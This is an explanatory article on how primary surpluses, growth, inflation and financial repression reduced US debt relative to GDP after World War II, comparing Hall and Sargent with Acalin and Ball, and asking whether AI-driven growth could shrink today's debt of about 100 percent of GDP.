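# What reduced government debt after World War II, and whether AI-driven growth could do the same

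## What makes a government's debt ratio rise or fall?

A government that spends more than it collects in taxes borrows the difference, mostly by selling bonds, which are promises to repay a set sum on a set date, with interest. Its debt is everything it still owes from past borrowing. A given debt is easier for a large economy to bear than a small one, so economists usually use the debt ratio, which is the debt divided by a year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the economy produces in that year. The US ratio usually counts debt held by the public, which includes bonds owned by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but excludes what one part of the government owes another, such as the bonds in the Social Security trust fund.

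World War II pushed the US debt ratio from 42 percent in 1941 to 106 percent in 1946. By 1974 it was down to 23 percent, and many economists credit growth for the fall. Acalin and Ball (2023), in *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?*, quote two well-known statements of this view. Douglas Elmendorf and Gregory Mankiw wrote in 1999 that "an important factor behind the dramatic drop" was GDP growth above the interest rate on the debt. Paul Krugman wrote in 2012 that the war debt "was never repaid and just became increasingly irrelevant as the U.S. economy grew". Krugman's claim is stronger, since "an important factor" leaves room for others, and his version, that the country grew out of its debt, became the popular one. Olivier Blanchard and others have since argued more generally that if the interest rate usually stays below the growth rate, a government can keep borrowing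 to cover its interest and never raise taxes, and the ratio will still fall. Acalin and Ball attribute much less of the postwar fall to growth.

Some people now expect growth driven by artificial intelligence to reduce government debt again. The Council on Foreign Relations' podcast episode *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* starts from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement at a Group of 20 meeting about how the country can grow its way out of debt. Fortune (2026) names Elon Musk among the business leaders who present AI-driven productivity as a fix. A modest version of the idea needs only somewhat faster growth than usual. A much bolder version depends on transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by automating most human work. Some economists think such AI could bring explosive growth of 20 to 30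 percent a year or more, about ten times today's rate.

### The debt equation

Both the postwar story and the AI story are claims about the same piece of bookkeeping. Acalin and Ball write it like this:

D(t) = (1 + i) × D(t−1) − P

D(t) is the debt at the end of this year, and D(t−1) is the debt a year earlier. The average interest rate on all existing debt is i, calculated as this year's interest bill divided by last year's debt. It can be quite different from the rate on newly sold bonds. P is the primary balance, which is government revenue minus all spending other than interest. A positive P is a primary surplus, and a negative P is a primary deficit. This year's debt is therefore last year's debt plus interest, minus the primary balance.

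The equation never fits real accounts perfectly. Acalin and Ball add a residual in their appendix for items such as changes in the Treasury's cash holdings. In other countries and centuries the residual can be large, because it includes defaults and private debts that a government takes over.

To get from debt to the debt ratio, divide everything by this year's GDP. Call the growth rate of GDP in current dollars z, so that this year's GDP is (1 + z) times last year's. With small letters for shares of GDP, the equation becomes:

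d(t) = (1 + i) / (1 + z) × d(t−1) − p

Subtracting last year's ratio from both sides leaves the yearly change:

d(t) − d(t−1) = (i − z) / (1 + z) × d(t−1) − p

Interest increases the debt, while economic growth increases GDP. If GDP grows faster than the debt, the ratio falls even if the government repays nothing. The interest-growth gap, i − z, multiplies the existing ratio, so a gap of minus one point takes about one point a year off a ratio of 100 percent but only half a point off a ratio of 50 percent. Bobby Kogan and Jared Bernstein stress in the Center for American Progress' *Why the National Debt Matters More Than It Used To* that a high ratio magnifies the gap's effect, making heavy debt easier to shrink when the growth rate exceeds the interest rate and harder to contain when it falls below it.

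Economists more often write the gap as r − g, where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is real growth. This is the same gap, because the nominal interest rate is roughly r plus inflation and nominal growth is roughly g plus inflation, so inflation cancels in the subtraction. The cancellation is exact in the ratio form, where (1 + i) / (1 + z) equals (1 + r) / (1 + g), as long as both real rates are calculated with the same price index.

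Inflation affects the debt ratio through r, the realised real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus the inflation that actually occurred. Eichengreen and Esteves (2022) make this point in *Up and away?* because they expect readers to object that inflation has wiped out government debts and yet seems to be missing from the equation. Lenders base their decisions on the expected real rate, which is the interest rate minus the inflation they foresee when they lend. When inflation is higher than they foresaw, the realised rate falls below the expected one, and the gap between r and the growth rate narrows or turns negative.

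### One economy, changed one piece at a time

In a hypothetical country, debt equals GDP, the interest rate is 4 percent, real growth is 2 percent, inflation is 2 percent, and the primary balance is zero. Nominal growth is then about 4 percent, so the gap between the interest rate and nominal growth is zero and the debt ratio stays where it is. Each row below changes only one thing.

| What changes | Ratio after year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
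|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Primary surplus of 1 percent of GDP | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Real growth of 3 percent | 99.0 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Interest rate of 3 percent on all debt | 99.0 | 98.1 | 97.1 |
| Inflation of 5 percent, interest locked at 4 percent for three years | 97.2 | 94.5 | 91.8 |
| Inflation of 5 percent, a third of the debt refinanced each year | 97.2 | 95.4 | 94.5 |
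| Inflation of 5 percent, all debt refinanced each year | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Inflation of 5 percent, foreseen by all lenders from the start | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When debt equals 100 percent of GDP, raising the primary surplus by one percent of GDP, raising growth by one percentage point or lowering the interest rate by one percentage point reduces the ratio by nearly the same amount. The fall in the ratio alone therefore doesn't show which of them caused it.

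This example changes one thing at a time, but in real economies several things change at once. If growth and the interest rate both rise by a percentage point, the ratio in the example stays at 100 despite the extra growth. Eichengreen and Esteves warn that their formulas are accounting and don't identify causes, because inflation, growth, interest and the budget all affect one another. For instance, heavy debt may slow growth, and a primary deficit may speed it up. Kogan and Bernstein worry about a loop in which a rising ratio pushes interest rates up and growth down, which then raises the ratio further. If AI speeds up growth, it may also make borrowing more expensive.

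The surplus row also shows that the ratio can fall while the debt itself grows. If the country starts with a debt of $1,000 billion, after three years of primary surpluses it owes about $1,091 billion, or 9 percent more, because a surplus of 1 percent of GDP covers only about a quarter of the interest bill. The ratio still falls because GDP grows by more than 12 percent. To owe fewer dollars, the government would need revenue above all its spending, including interest. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower deficits, points out that closing the whole deficit would stop the debt from growing but would not reduce what the country already owes. That is true of the debt in dollars, but three years of a fully balanced budget would still bring the invented country's ratio down to about 89 percent.

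### Why inflation works only on old promises

Lenders who expect higher inflation ask for a higher interest rate, so inflation shrinks the ratio only where the government has already fixed its rate. Eichengreen and Esteves list three situations in which inflation does not shrink it: the bonds are indexed, so payments rise with prices; the whole debt falls due every period, so the government keeps borrowing at current rates; or lenders forecast inflation perfectly. They note that none of these applied for most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

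Surprise inflation is inflation above what lenders expected when they bought the debt, so the date of purchase matters a lot. By the early 1970s everyone knew prices were rising fast, but someone who had bought a long-term bond in the early 1960s had not expected this and was still collecting the old interest rate. Acalin and Ball therefore compare each year's inflation with what lenders expected at the various dates when the government sold the bonds still outstanding. In the 1960s and 1970s, inflation was persistently above expectations, especially those from ten years before. After the Federal Reserve brought it down in the 1980s, inflation was usually lower than lenders had expected, so the government paid more in real terms than either side had anticipated.

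How long a surprise keeps lowering the debt ratio depends on maturity, the time until a bond falls due. If a government refinances a third of its debt each year, as in one row of the table, the ratio drops 2.8 points in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 0.9 in the third, after which the whole debt carries the new rate. If the rate on all the debt is locked in for three years, the total fall is half as large again. Smith (2026) notes in *The US debt-to-GDP ratio since 1946* that most US debt is still fixed in dollars, but that its average maturity is far shorter than after the war. The shorter maturity lets lenders reprice the debt much sooner.

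Surprise inflation leaves lenders with less than they expected, but a government can also hold down their returns from the start through financial repression. Economists use this term for rules and policies that make savers and banks hold government debt at interest rates below what a free market would pay. The clearest American case is the interest-rate peg of 1942 to 1951. At the Treasury's request, the Federal Reserve capped yields at levels from 0.375 percent on Treasury bills, which fall due within a year, to 2.5 percent on 30-year bonds. It enforced the caps by offering to buy any quantity of bonds at those yields. Bonds sold under the peg kept paying its low rates long after 1951, and postwar inflation reduced their real value.

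To see how growth would have affected the debt ratio without such help, Acalin and Ball estimate an undistorted rate, the real interest rate the government would have paid with no peg and no surprise inflation. This differs from the neutral rate that central banks use as a guide, which is the real rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slows.

### The United States in 2026

The US debt ratio is back near its postwar peak. *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) puts debt held by the public at $32.2 trillion on September 30, 2026, the end of the government's fiscal year. That was 100.03 percent of GDP, the first year-end figure above 100 percent since 1946. The calculation uses a first estimate of GDP for the summer quarter, and a small revision could move the ratio back below 100 percent.

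The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, projected in February that federal debt would rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036, well above the 1946 record of 106 percent (CBO 2026). CBO assumed that tax and spending laws would stay broadly as they are. It projected that the primary deficit would fall from 2.6 percent of GDP to 2.1 percent over the same period.

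The debt equation reproduces this projection quite closely. For 2027, CBO's budget table shows a starting debt of $32,095 billion, net interest of $1,108 billion and a primary deficit of $779 billion. These add up to $33,982 billion, only $23 billion less than the table's year-end debt of $34,005 billion. The implied average interest rate is about 3.5 percent, and implied nominal GDP growth is about 4.4 percent. Growth therefore exceeds the interest rate, the condition Blanchard found reassuring, and this lowers the debt ratio by roughly 0.9 points. But the primary deficit adds 2.3 points, so the ratio still rises by about 1.5 points.

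By 2036 even that help is gone, because the same table implies an average interest rate of about 4 percent, while real growth of 1.8 percent and inflation of around 2 percent add up to about 3.8 percent. Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, told Krugman in *Jared Bernstein on Debt* (Krugman 2026) that he had spent years pushing back against alarm over the debt because growth exceeded the interest rate. He changed his mind when the two rates drew close together, before the latest rise in bond yields.

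The February projection may already be too optimistic. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) put the fiscal 2026 deficit about $135 billion above CBO's figure and interest at a record 3.4 percent of GDP. The committee, which favours smaller deficits, now expects much higher interest payments and lower tariff revenue than CBO assumed in February. Once the interest rate exceeds the growth rate, the debt ratio rises unless the government runs a large enough primary surplus.

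## How much did growth, inflation and budget surpluses each reduce US war debt?

Primary surpluses, real growth and bursts of inflation all lowered the US debt-to-GDP ratio after World War II. The best-known attempt to measure each one's share is *Interest rate risk and other determinants of post WWII U.S. government debt/GDP* (2010; final journal version 2011), by the economists George Hall of Brandeis University and Thomas Sargent of New York University. They split each year's change in the ratio into contributions from real growth, inflation, the returns that bondholders earned and the primary balance, then added up each contribution over the years.

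### Debt at market prices

Lenders' returns are the hardest part to measure. The Treasury's official interest figure is the sum of coupons, the regular payments on notes and bonds, and the discount at which it sells short-term bills. This is the cash the Treasury needs each year to service the debt, and it can differ widely from what lenders earn.

Hall and Sargent give an extreme example. Suppose a government sells only ten-year zero-coupon bonds, which pay nothing until they fall due. Each year it buys back all its bonds, which then have nine years left to run, and pays for them by selling new ten-year bonds. It never pays a coupon and no bond ever falls due, so its official interest is always zero. Investors still earn a return, because a bond is worth more with nine years left than with ten. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a bond that will pay $100 in ten years sells for $67.56, and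 a year later it sells for $70.26. The government has to borrow the extra $2.70 to buy it back, so its debt grows by 4 percent a year.

The government can also gain when bond prices fall. If interest rates rise to 5 percent during the year, the nine-year bond sells for $64.46. The holder loses 4.6 percent, and the government can buy back the bond for less than it borrowed.

For this reason Hall and Sargent value the debt at market prices and count bondholders' capital gains and losses as part of what the government pays. They treat each bond as a bundle of promised payments, price each payment using the yields of the day, and calculate a one-year return for every maturity. Savings bonds and other debt that investors can't trade, which made up about a third of the debt in the early years, have no market price, so Hall and Sargent infer their return as whatever makes the budget equation balance.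 As a check, they also assume that this debt earned the same return as the tradable debt, which changes its contribution for 1945 to 1974 by only 1.9 points of GDP.

The two methods give similar long-run averages. From 1942 to 2009, official interest minus inflation averaged 1.5 percent of the debt a year, and the market-based real return averaged 1.6 percent. But the market-based return varied much more from year to year, so the choice of method matters for a period such as the late 1940s, when bondholders did unusually badly.

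### The fall from 1945 to 1974

At market prices, the debt ratio fell from 97.2 percent at the end of 1945 to 16.9 percent at the end of 1974. Hall and Sargent divide the fall like this:

| Source of the fall | Points of GDP | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Primary surpluses | 34.7 | 42% |
| Real GDP growth | 31.8 | 39% |
| Negative real returns to bondholders | 15.8 | 19% |
| Sum of the parts | 82.3 | 100% |
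| Actual fall | 80.3 | |

The parts add up to two points too many. One reason is that Hall and Sargent add and subtract percentage changes that compound. If prices rise by 10 percent and output by 4 percent, adding them gives a 14 percent fall in a fixed debt relative to GDP, but the true figure is 12.6 percent. The other reason is that the national accounts give many early figures to only one or two significant digits and don't fully agree with the Treasury's books.

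The shares are similar under other measures of the debt. Hall and Sargent's earlier draft (January 2010) covered only tradable bonds in private hands, for which the ratio fell from 66.2 to 11.3 percent. It attributed about a fifth of the fall to inflation and split the rest almost equally between growth and surpluses. Acalin and Ball repeated Hall and Sargent's calculation using the debt's face value and official interest payments. They attributed 29.6 points of the fall to surpluses and 48.1 points to growth and real interest together, compared with Hall and Sargent's 47.6 points for growth and real interest.

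So growth accounted for a large part of the postwar fall but well short of all of it, and Krugman's statement that the debt "was never repaid" leaves out primary surpluses, the largest item in the table. Hall and Sargent's paper can be cited to credit either surpluses or growth, however, depending on the years chosen. Between 1945 and 2009 the ratio fell by 48.4 points, and primary surpluses account for only 6.2 points because later deficits cancelled most of the earlier surpluses. Growth lowered the ratio by about 65 points over the same period, while positive real returns to bondholders raised it. Hall and Sargent conclude that growth was "far and away the largest contributor" over the whole period.

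### Losses on long-term bonds

The 15.8 points in the table are inflation's effect minus the effect of bondholders' nominal returns. Inflation alone lowered the ratio by 50.2 points between 1945 and 1974, but those returns raised it by 32.8. (The difference is 17.4 rather than 15.8, again because of the approximation.) Most of the inflation only offset interest the government was paying anyway.

Holders of long-term bonds bore most of the loss. Hall and Sargent estimate that bonds with five or more years to run account for about 10.7 of the 11.6 points lost on tradable debt. This slightly overstates their share, because only the 10.7 figure comes from simply subtracting inflation from nominal returns. Using that method for every maturity gives a total loss of 13.3 points, about four fifths of it on long-term bonds. Each of the two shorter-maturity groups, which the Treasury refinanced more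 often, lost only 1.3 points over 29 years.

Many people held long-term bonds because they paid higher rates and seemed to carry little risk, Hall said in the Mercatus Center's *BONUS* podcast interview. The wartime interest-rate peg set those higher rates and kept bond prices from falling, while price controls held inflation down. After the war the government lifted price controls, and two years of roughly 10 percent inflation cut the real value of the debt by about a fifth. Interest rates rose after the peg ended, and bond prices fell. Hall adds that owners of savings bonds may not have noticed their losses because they had no market price to check.

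Such losses are common in wartime. *Are Government Bonds Safe in Times of War and Pandemic?* (Jiang, Lustig and colleagues, 2026) studied three centuries of British and American government debt and found that surprise inflation and financial repression pushed bond returns a cumulative 31 percent below economic growth over four years of war. In peacetime, returns exceeded growth.

Inflation was high again in the 1970s, but it reduced the debt far less. By then the ratio was below 20 percent, and the average maturity of tradable debt had fallen from about seven years to about two. Hall and Sargent attribute part of the drop in maturity to a law that barred the Treasury from paying more than 4.25 percent on long-term bonds. Market rates were above that limit in the 1960s and early 1970s, so the Treasury had to borrow for shorter periods and gained much less from inflation than it otherwise would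 have. Congress repealed the limit in 1975. Between 1974 and 1981, negative real returns on tradable debt lowered the ratio by only 0.6 points. Once inflation came down in the 1980s, real returns to long-term bondholders accounted for 9.8 points of the 28.3-point rise in the ratio between 1981 and 1993.

### A larger estimate of inflation's role

Inflation looks more important in *Using inflation to erode the US public debt*, where Aizenman and Marion (2011) estimate that it cut the 1946 debt ratio of 108.6 percent by more than a third within a decade. In an earlier summary, they put the cut at almost 40 percent. They reasoned from the debt's average maturity of nine years in 1946 and average inflation of 4.2 percent a year from then until 1955.

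Hall and Sargent respond in a footnote that Aizenman and Marion's method divides the 1946 debt-to-GDP ratio by 1.378, because prices rose by 37.8 percent between 1946 and 1955. Hall and Sargent's own accounting gives inflation a smaller role over the same years, "about 23 percent", though they don't specify what that is a percentage of.

Part of the disagreement seems to come from treating a rise in prices as an equal fall in the real value of debt. A price rise of 37.8 percent reduces the real value of a fixed sum by 27 percent, because 1 divided by 1.378 is 0.73. Nine years of compound inflation at 4.2 percent would reduce it by 31 percent. The figure of almost 40 percent looks like the price rise itself, which also equals nine times 4.2.

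The methods differ too. Dividing the whole 1946 ratio by the rise in prices treats all the debt as if it stayed outstanding for the full period and earned no interest. But the Treasury replaced its short-term debt many times, and lenders collected interest throughout. Hall and Sargent instead apply each year's inflation to the debt ratio at the start of that year, a ratio that shrank over time, and offset the result with bondholders' returns. Their method is the better measure of how much lenders lost.

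Aizenman and Marion have better support for their claim that inflation reduces debt more when its maturity is longer. They calculate that five extra percentage points of inflation from 1946 on would have lowered the debt ratio by 45 percent, from 108.6 to 59.3. In 1975, when the average maturity was under three years, the same extra inflation would have lowered it by only 13 percent, from 25.3 to 21.9.

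### How the surpluses came about

The largest primary surpluses came right after the war. Acalin and Ball put them at 3.6 percent of GDP in fiscal year 1947 and 6.3 percent in 1948, together about a third of the total for 1947 to 1974. After 1948, the primary balance ranged from a surplus of 3.4 percent to a deficit of 1.5 percent. The average for the whole period was a surplus of 1.1 percent.

The surpluses came mainly from the end of wartime spending. Congress cut taxes in 1945, in what Tax Notes calls the largest single tax cut between 1940 and 1968, but spending fell so far that the budget still moved into surplus. In fiscal 1948 the government took in $44.7 billion and spent $36.3 billion, including interest. Time magazine called the $8.4 billion difference the biggest surplus in US history. Revenue was $1.4 billion higher than the year before, and spending was $6.2 billion lower, largely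 because of military savings and delays in foreign aid.

By then the national debt had fallen by $27 billion from its 1946 peak, to $252 billion. The surpluses of fiscal 1947 and 1948 totaled only about $9 billion, and part of the 1948 surplus went into the Treasury's cash fund, so surpluses can't account for most of the drop. The rest must have come from the debt equation's residual, chiefly changes in the Treasury's cash balance.

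The government kept taxes high enough for these surpluses only after a long fight. Republicans in Congress wanted to cut income taxes, and President Harry Truman wanted to pay down the debt. In April 1947 he announced that the year's expected deficit of $2.3 billion had turned into a surplus of about $1.25 billion (Truman Library, 1947). In June he vetoed a tax cut. He argued in his veto message, also in the Truman Library, that if the government did not reduce its debt in a boom, it would probably never reduce it much. He also said the cut would add to inflation and favour the rich, saving a family earning $2,500 less than $30 a year and one earning $500,000 nearly $60,000.

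The House fell two votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed to override Truman's first veto of the tax cut, The Press reported in *Tax Reduction in U.S* (1947). Congress passed the same cut again with a later starting date, and Truman (1947) vetoed it again in July. The Senate voted 57 to 36 to override the second veto, five votes short of two-thirds, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 80th Congress*.

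Truman lost the third fight over tax cuts in April 1948, when Congress overrode his veto of a $5 billion-a-year cut on the day he issued it. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1948), he warned that the cut would probably turn a planned surplus of $4.8 billion for fiscal 1949 into a deficit, because spending on veterans, foreign aid and the armed forces was rising. He also accused Congress of "fiscal sleight-of-hand" for charging $3 billion of the next year's European aid to the 1948 budget, which shifted spending between the two years without changing their combined total.

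Surpluses continued in most years even after this defeat. Acalin and Ball attribute this to a strong political consensus for budget restraint in the 1950s and 1960s. Hall points out that the government paid for the Korean War on a balanced budget, unlike the world wars. He says the habit of running surpluses after a war ended with Vietnam.

### Limits of the accounting

Hall and Sargent's figures divide the fall in the debt ratio among growth, inflation and surpluses, but they don't show how much the ratio would have fallen if one of these had been different. Defending his vetoes in 1948, Truman argued that the surplus, and its use to repay debt, was the most important force holding inflation back. If he was right, smaller surpluses would have meant more inflation and bigger losses for bondholders, and the debt ratio might have fallen almost as much. The surpluses also depended on the boom,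 because a weaker economy would have brought in less tax. Truman himself tied his demand for a surplus to high employment and national income.

Adding up the primary surpluses overstates how much they reduced the debt ratio, even if growth, inflation and interest rates would have been the same without them. Acalin and Ball attribute 29.6 percentage points of the fall to surpluses by this method. When they recalculate the debt path with a primary balance of zero in every year, the 1974 ratio is only 17 points higher than it actually was. Without the surpluses, the government would have owed more in the early years, but growth and low real interest rates would then have shrunk that extra debt relative to GDP.

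A bigger problem for the claim that the country grew out of its debt is that the 31.8 points for growth are a gross figure, counted before real returns to lenders. Suppose debt equals GDP, the economy grows by 3.5 percent after inflation, and lenders earn 2.5 percent after inflation. The debt ratio then falls by about one point a year, which Hall and Sargent's accounting splits into a 3.5-point reduction from growth and a 2.5-point increase from returns to lenders. In the decades after the war, real returns were negative overall, so they lowered the ratio further. But Acalin and Ball's undistorted rate is positive, and paying it would have offset part of the reduction from growth.

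## Would growth alone have reduced US war debt?

Growth alone would have reduced the US debt ratio after the war, but probably by less than half as much as it actually fell. In *Did the United States Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?* (2026), Acalin and Ball recalculate the debt from 1946 onward as if the government had kept its primary balance at zero and paid lenders the undistorted interest rate. On that path, the ratio falls from 106 percent in 1946 to 74 percent in 1974, when the actual ratio was 23 percent. The headline figures are the same in the 2023 working paper and the journal version.

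### How the calculation works

The recalculated debt starts at its actual level at the end of fiscal year 1946 and then follows the debt equation year by year, using actual GDP growth. Removing the primary surpluses only requires setting P to zero. Correcting the interest rate is harder because in any given year the government was paying interest on bonds it had sold at many different dates, some under the peg and some after it, to lenders with different expectations about inflation.

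Acalin and Ball therefore worked out how much of each year's debt the government had sold in each earlier year. They call this the reverse maturity structure because it groups debt by the time since it was sold rather than the time until it is due. They used monthly records of individual Treasury securities. After 1960 these records leave out savings bonds and other debt that investors can't trade, so Acalin and Ball assume that the age mix of this debt stayed as it was in 1960. Such debt fell from 23 percent of the total in 1960 to 3 percent by 2022.

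In 1951, debt more than five years old made up 48 percent of the total, because so many wartime bonds were still outstanding. From 1975 on, the share stayed between 10 and 25 percent.

The correction to the interest rate depends on when the government sold the bond:

- For bonds from before fiscal 1943, roughly when the peg began, Acalin and Ball leave the rate alone, because nobody measured long-term inflation expectations at the time.
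- For bonds from the peg years, fiscal 1943 to 1951, they replace the realised real rate with an estimate of what a free market would have paid.
- For bonds from fiscal 1952 on, they accept the expected real rate as a market rate and add any surprise inflation to the interest rate.

Suppose someone bought a 20-year bond in 1960 expecting 2 percent inflation in 1974, but prices rose 8 percent that year. The correction adds six percentage points to the bond's interest rate for 1974, so the lender earns the real return they expected. Applying the correction to the whole debt is the same as assuming that every bond was indexed to inflation.

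To measure inflation surprises, Acalin and Ball need to know what inflation lenders expected at each date for each later year. For expectations one year ahead, they use surveys of economists, which cover the whole period after the peg. For ten years ahead, they use a Federal Reserve series that starts in 1968, and estimate earlier values from the one-year surveys, using the relationship between the two from 1968 to 1997. Between the one-year and ten-year points, they assume that expected inflation changes in a straight line for five years and then stays level. The long-term expectations for the 1950s and most of the 1960s are therefore estimates, and the surveyed economists may have expected different inflation from the people buying savings bonds.

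Acalin and Ball are more cautious with Treasury bills. They assume that unexpected inflation cost bill holders nothing after the peg ended, because the government refinances most bills within the year at rates that already reflect the latest inflation.

For the peg years, when no free-market rate existed, Acalin and Ball instead use the average expected real rate on government securities of the same maturity sold in the ten years after the peg, fiscal 1952 to 1961. That average is 1.7 percent for one-year debt, 2.2 percent for five-year, 2.5 percent for ten-year and 2.7 percent for thirty-year.

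### Why nobody can separate the peg from surprise inflation

Acalin and Ball report one combined effect for the peg and surprise inflation. For example, a lender who held a 30-year bond sold under the peg at 2.5 percent earned a real return of minus 4.5 percent in a year with 7 percent inflation, about the average for consumer prices in fiscal 1947 to 1951. That return was 7.2 points below the stand-in real rate of 2.7 percent.

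If the lender expected no inflation, the expected real return was 2.5 percent, almost the free-market rate. The peg then accounts for only 0.2 points of the shortfall and surprise inflation for the other 7. If the lender expected 4 percent inflation, the expected real return was minus 1.5 percent, so the peg accounts for 4.2 points and surprise inflation for 3. The total is 7.2 points either way, so Acalin and Ball can estimate it without knowing what lenders expected.

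Dividing it would require measures of expected inflation, but Acalin and Ball found none for long-term expectations before 1951 or short-term expectations before 1947. They don't think anyone can make a good guess, because price controls held inflation down during the war and lenders may have had very different views about what would happen when the controls ended.

### Four paths from 106 percent

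Acalin and Ball compare the actual debt ratio with three recalculated paths. All of them start at 106 percent in 1946.

| Path | 1974 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 23 | 97 |
| Primary balance of zero, actual interest rates | 40 | 53 |
| Undistorted interest rates, actual primary balance | 51 | 123 |
| Primary balance of zero and undistorted rates (growth alone) | 74 | 84 |

In 1974 the growth-only path is 51 percentage points above the actual debt ratio. Removing the surpluses accounts for 17 of these points, and correcting the interest rate accounts for 28. The other 6 come from making both changes together, because without surpluses the government has more debt on which to pay the higher rate. Surpluses therefore lowered the 1974 ratio by 17 points at the interest rates the government actually paid, but would have lowered it by 23 points at undistorted rates.

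Most of the gain from low interest rates came very early. The correction to the average interest rate was 13 percentage points in 1947 and 8 points in 1951, when prices jumped while the peg held interest rates down. By 1951 the actual debt ratio was more than 20 points below the path with undistorted rates. The correction then stayed mostly small until the late 1960s. By 1974 it was above 4 points again, but actual debt was less than a quarter of GDP, so an inflation surprise of the same size lowered the ratio much less.

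Growth alone would have lowered the debt ratio by 32 points, or 39 percent of the actual fall of 83 points. From 1947 to 1979, real growth averaged 3.5 percent a year and the undistorted interest rate averaged 2.3 percent. With that 1.2-point gap and a primary balance of zero, a debt ratio takes about 60 years to halve, whereas the actual ratio fell by more than three quarters in 28 years.

### Why other accounts give growth a larger share

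Acalin and Ball also break down the actual 83-point fall by adding up each year's contributions, as Hall and Sargent do. By this method, growth above the undistorted interest rate accounts for only 11.7 points, interest-rate distortions for 36.3 and primary surpluses for 29.6. The remaining 5 points or so are the debt equation's residual, mainly changes in the Treasury's cash.

Growth contributed 11.7 points to the actual fall in the debt ratio, much less than the 32 points on the growth-only path, because the same interest-growth gap takes fewer points off a smaller ratio. Surpluses and low interest rates shrank the actual debt quickly, which left less for growth to reduce. On the growth-only path, the ratio never drops below 70 percent, so growth takes more points off it each year than it did in reality. The 32-point figure is better for judging whether a country can rely on growth alone.

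Hall and Sargent's figure for growth, 31.8 points, is close to those 32 points only by coincidence. They count the full effect of growth on the debt that actually existed, before subtracting any interest. A rough calculation connects their figure to the 11.7 points. With growth of 3.5 percent and an undistorted interest rate of 2.3 percent, interest would have cancelled about two thirds of growth's effect, or about 21 of the 31.8 points, leaving about 11.

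The same calculation works for interest rates. In Hall and Sargent's accounting, negative real returns to bondholders lowered the ratio by 15.8 points. Had the government paid the undistorted rate, interest would have raised the ratio by about 21 points instead. The difference is about 37 points, close to Acalin and Ball's 36.3 for distortions. (The match is only approximate, because the average rates run to 1979 and the two papers measure debt differently.)

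So the two papers broadly agree on what happened to the debt. They differ on whether to subtract normal interest before crediting growth.

### The gap closes after 1980

On the growth-only path, the debt ratio falls to a low of 70 percent in 1979 and then climbs to 84 percent by 2022. From 1980 to 2022, the undistorted interest rate averaged 2.8 percent, half a point higher than before, while real growth averaged 2.6 percent, down 0.9 points. The interest rate minus the growth rate therefore rose from minus 1.2 points to plus 0.2, and slower growth accounts for almost two thirds of that rise. Over the full 76 years, growth alone takes 22 points off the debt ratio, which is why Acalin and Ball conclude that growth has reduced debt only slightly.

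Acalin and Ball attribute the rise after 1979 to the undistorted rate exceeding growth, but that gap explains only part of it. A gap of 0.2 percentage points, compounded over 43 years, raises a ratio of 70 percent to about 76 percent. Much of the rest comes from the residual, which they keep at its historical values on every path. Since 2008 the residual has included large swings in the Treasury's cash during fights over the debt ceiling, as well as stimulus payments during the 2008–2009 recession and the pandemic. When they set the residual to zero in their appendix, the growth-only path is at 78 percent in 1974 and 77 percent in 2022, so growth and interest roughly offset each other over that period.

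The estimate of the later rise also changed between versions, so the figure for 1974 is a firmer basis for conclusions than the one for 2022. In a February 2023 draft, Acalin and Ball (2023) wrote that the rise after the postwar decades reversed most of the earlier fall. In the later versions, it reverses 14 of the 36 points.

Lower-than-expected inflation made the later rise in the debt ratio steeper. With a primary balance of zero, the ratio would have risen by 19 percentage points between 1979 and 2022 at the interest rates the government actually paid, compared with 14 points at undistorted rates. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that returns on government debt exceed growth in peacetime.

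The actual ratio of debt to GDP rose from 23 percent in 1974 to 97 percent in 2022. Acalin and Ball attribute most of the rise to primary deficits rather than interest. These deficits followed tax cuts, especially those of the early 1980s, and grew much larger after the financial crisis and during the pandemic. If the government had kept its primary balance at zero from 1946 on, with neither the postwar surpluses nor the later deficits, its debt in 2022 would have been 53 percent of GDP.

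### Blanchard's case that interest rates usually stay below growth

Acalin and Ball's result for the years since 1980 seems to contradict an influential argument by Blanchard (2019). In his presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates*, he argued that safe interest rates below the growth rate are "more the historical norm than the exception" in the United States.

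From 1950 to 2018, nominal GDP grew by an average of 6.3 percent a year, while interest rates averaged 5.6 percent on ten-year Treasury bonds and 4.7 percent on one-year bills. The one-year rate was below the growth rate in every decade except the 1980s, and the ten-year rate was below it in four of the seven. Blanchard weighted the two rates to match the average maturity of the debt and subtracted the tax investors pay on the interest, which brought the government's average borrowing cost down to 3.8 percent.

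He also ran an experiment much like Acalin and Ball's path without surpluses, starting from the actual debt ratio in various past years and assuming a primary balance of zero from then on. The ratio eventually fell from every starting date. Without the tax adjustment, the high interest rates of the 1980s pushed it up at first, but with the adjustment it rarely rose at all.

Acalin and Ball trace the disagreement to two choices of measurement. One is that Blanchard uses each year's market yields, while they use the interest the government paid on all its existing debt. Yields mostly fell after the early 1980s, but the government kept paying the older, higher rates on bonds it had already sold. If it sold a ten-year bond at 12 percent and yields dropped to 8 percent five years later, it still owed 12 percent until the bond matured.

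The other choice is whether to count the tax on bond interest as money the government gets back, as Blanchard does. He estimates the tax rate from the difference between yields on Treasuries and on municipal bonds, whose interest is free of federal tax. For one-year debt, this rate peaked at about 50 percent in the late 1970s, when inflation had pushed up nominal interest, and was close to zero by the financial crisis. Acalin and Ball reply that some of the money invested in government bonds would otherwise have gone into private capital, and the government would have taxed that income too. A dollar of debt probably displaces less than a dollar of capital, but a dollar of capital earns more and so brings in more tax. They assume these two effects cancel, but acknowledge that the right treatment isn't obvious.

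The two choices matter a lot for 1979 to 2017. With a primary balance of zero, the debt ratio rises on Acalin and Ball's measure. On Blanchard's pre-tax measure, it rises until 2002 and then falls back to about where it began. On his after-tax measure, it falls significantly.

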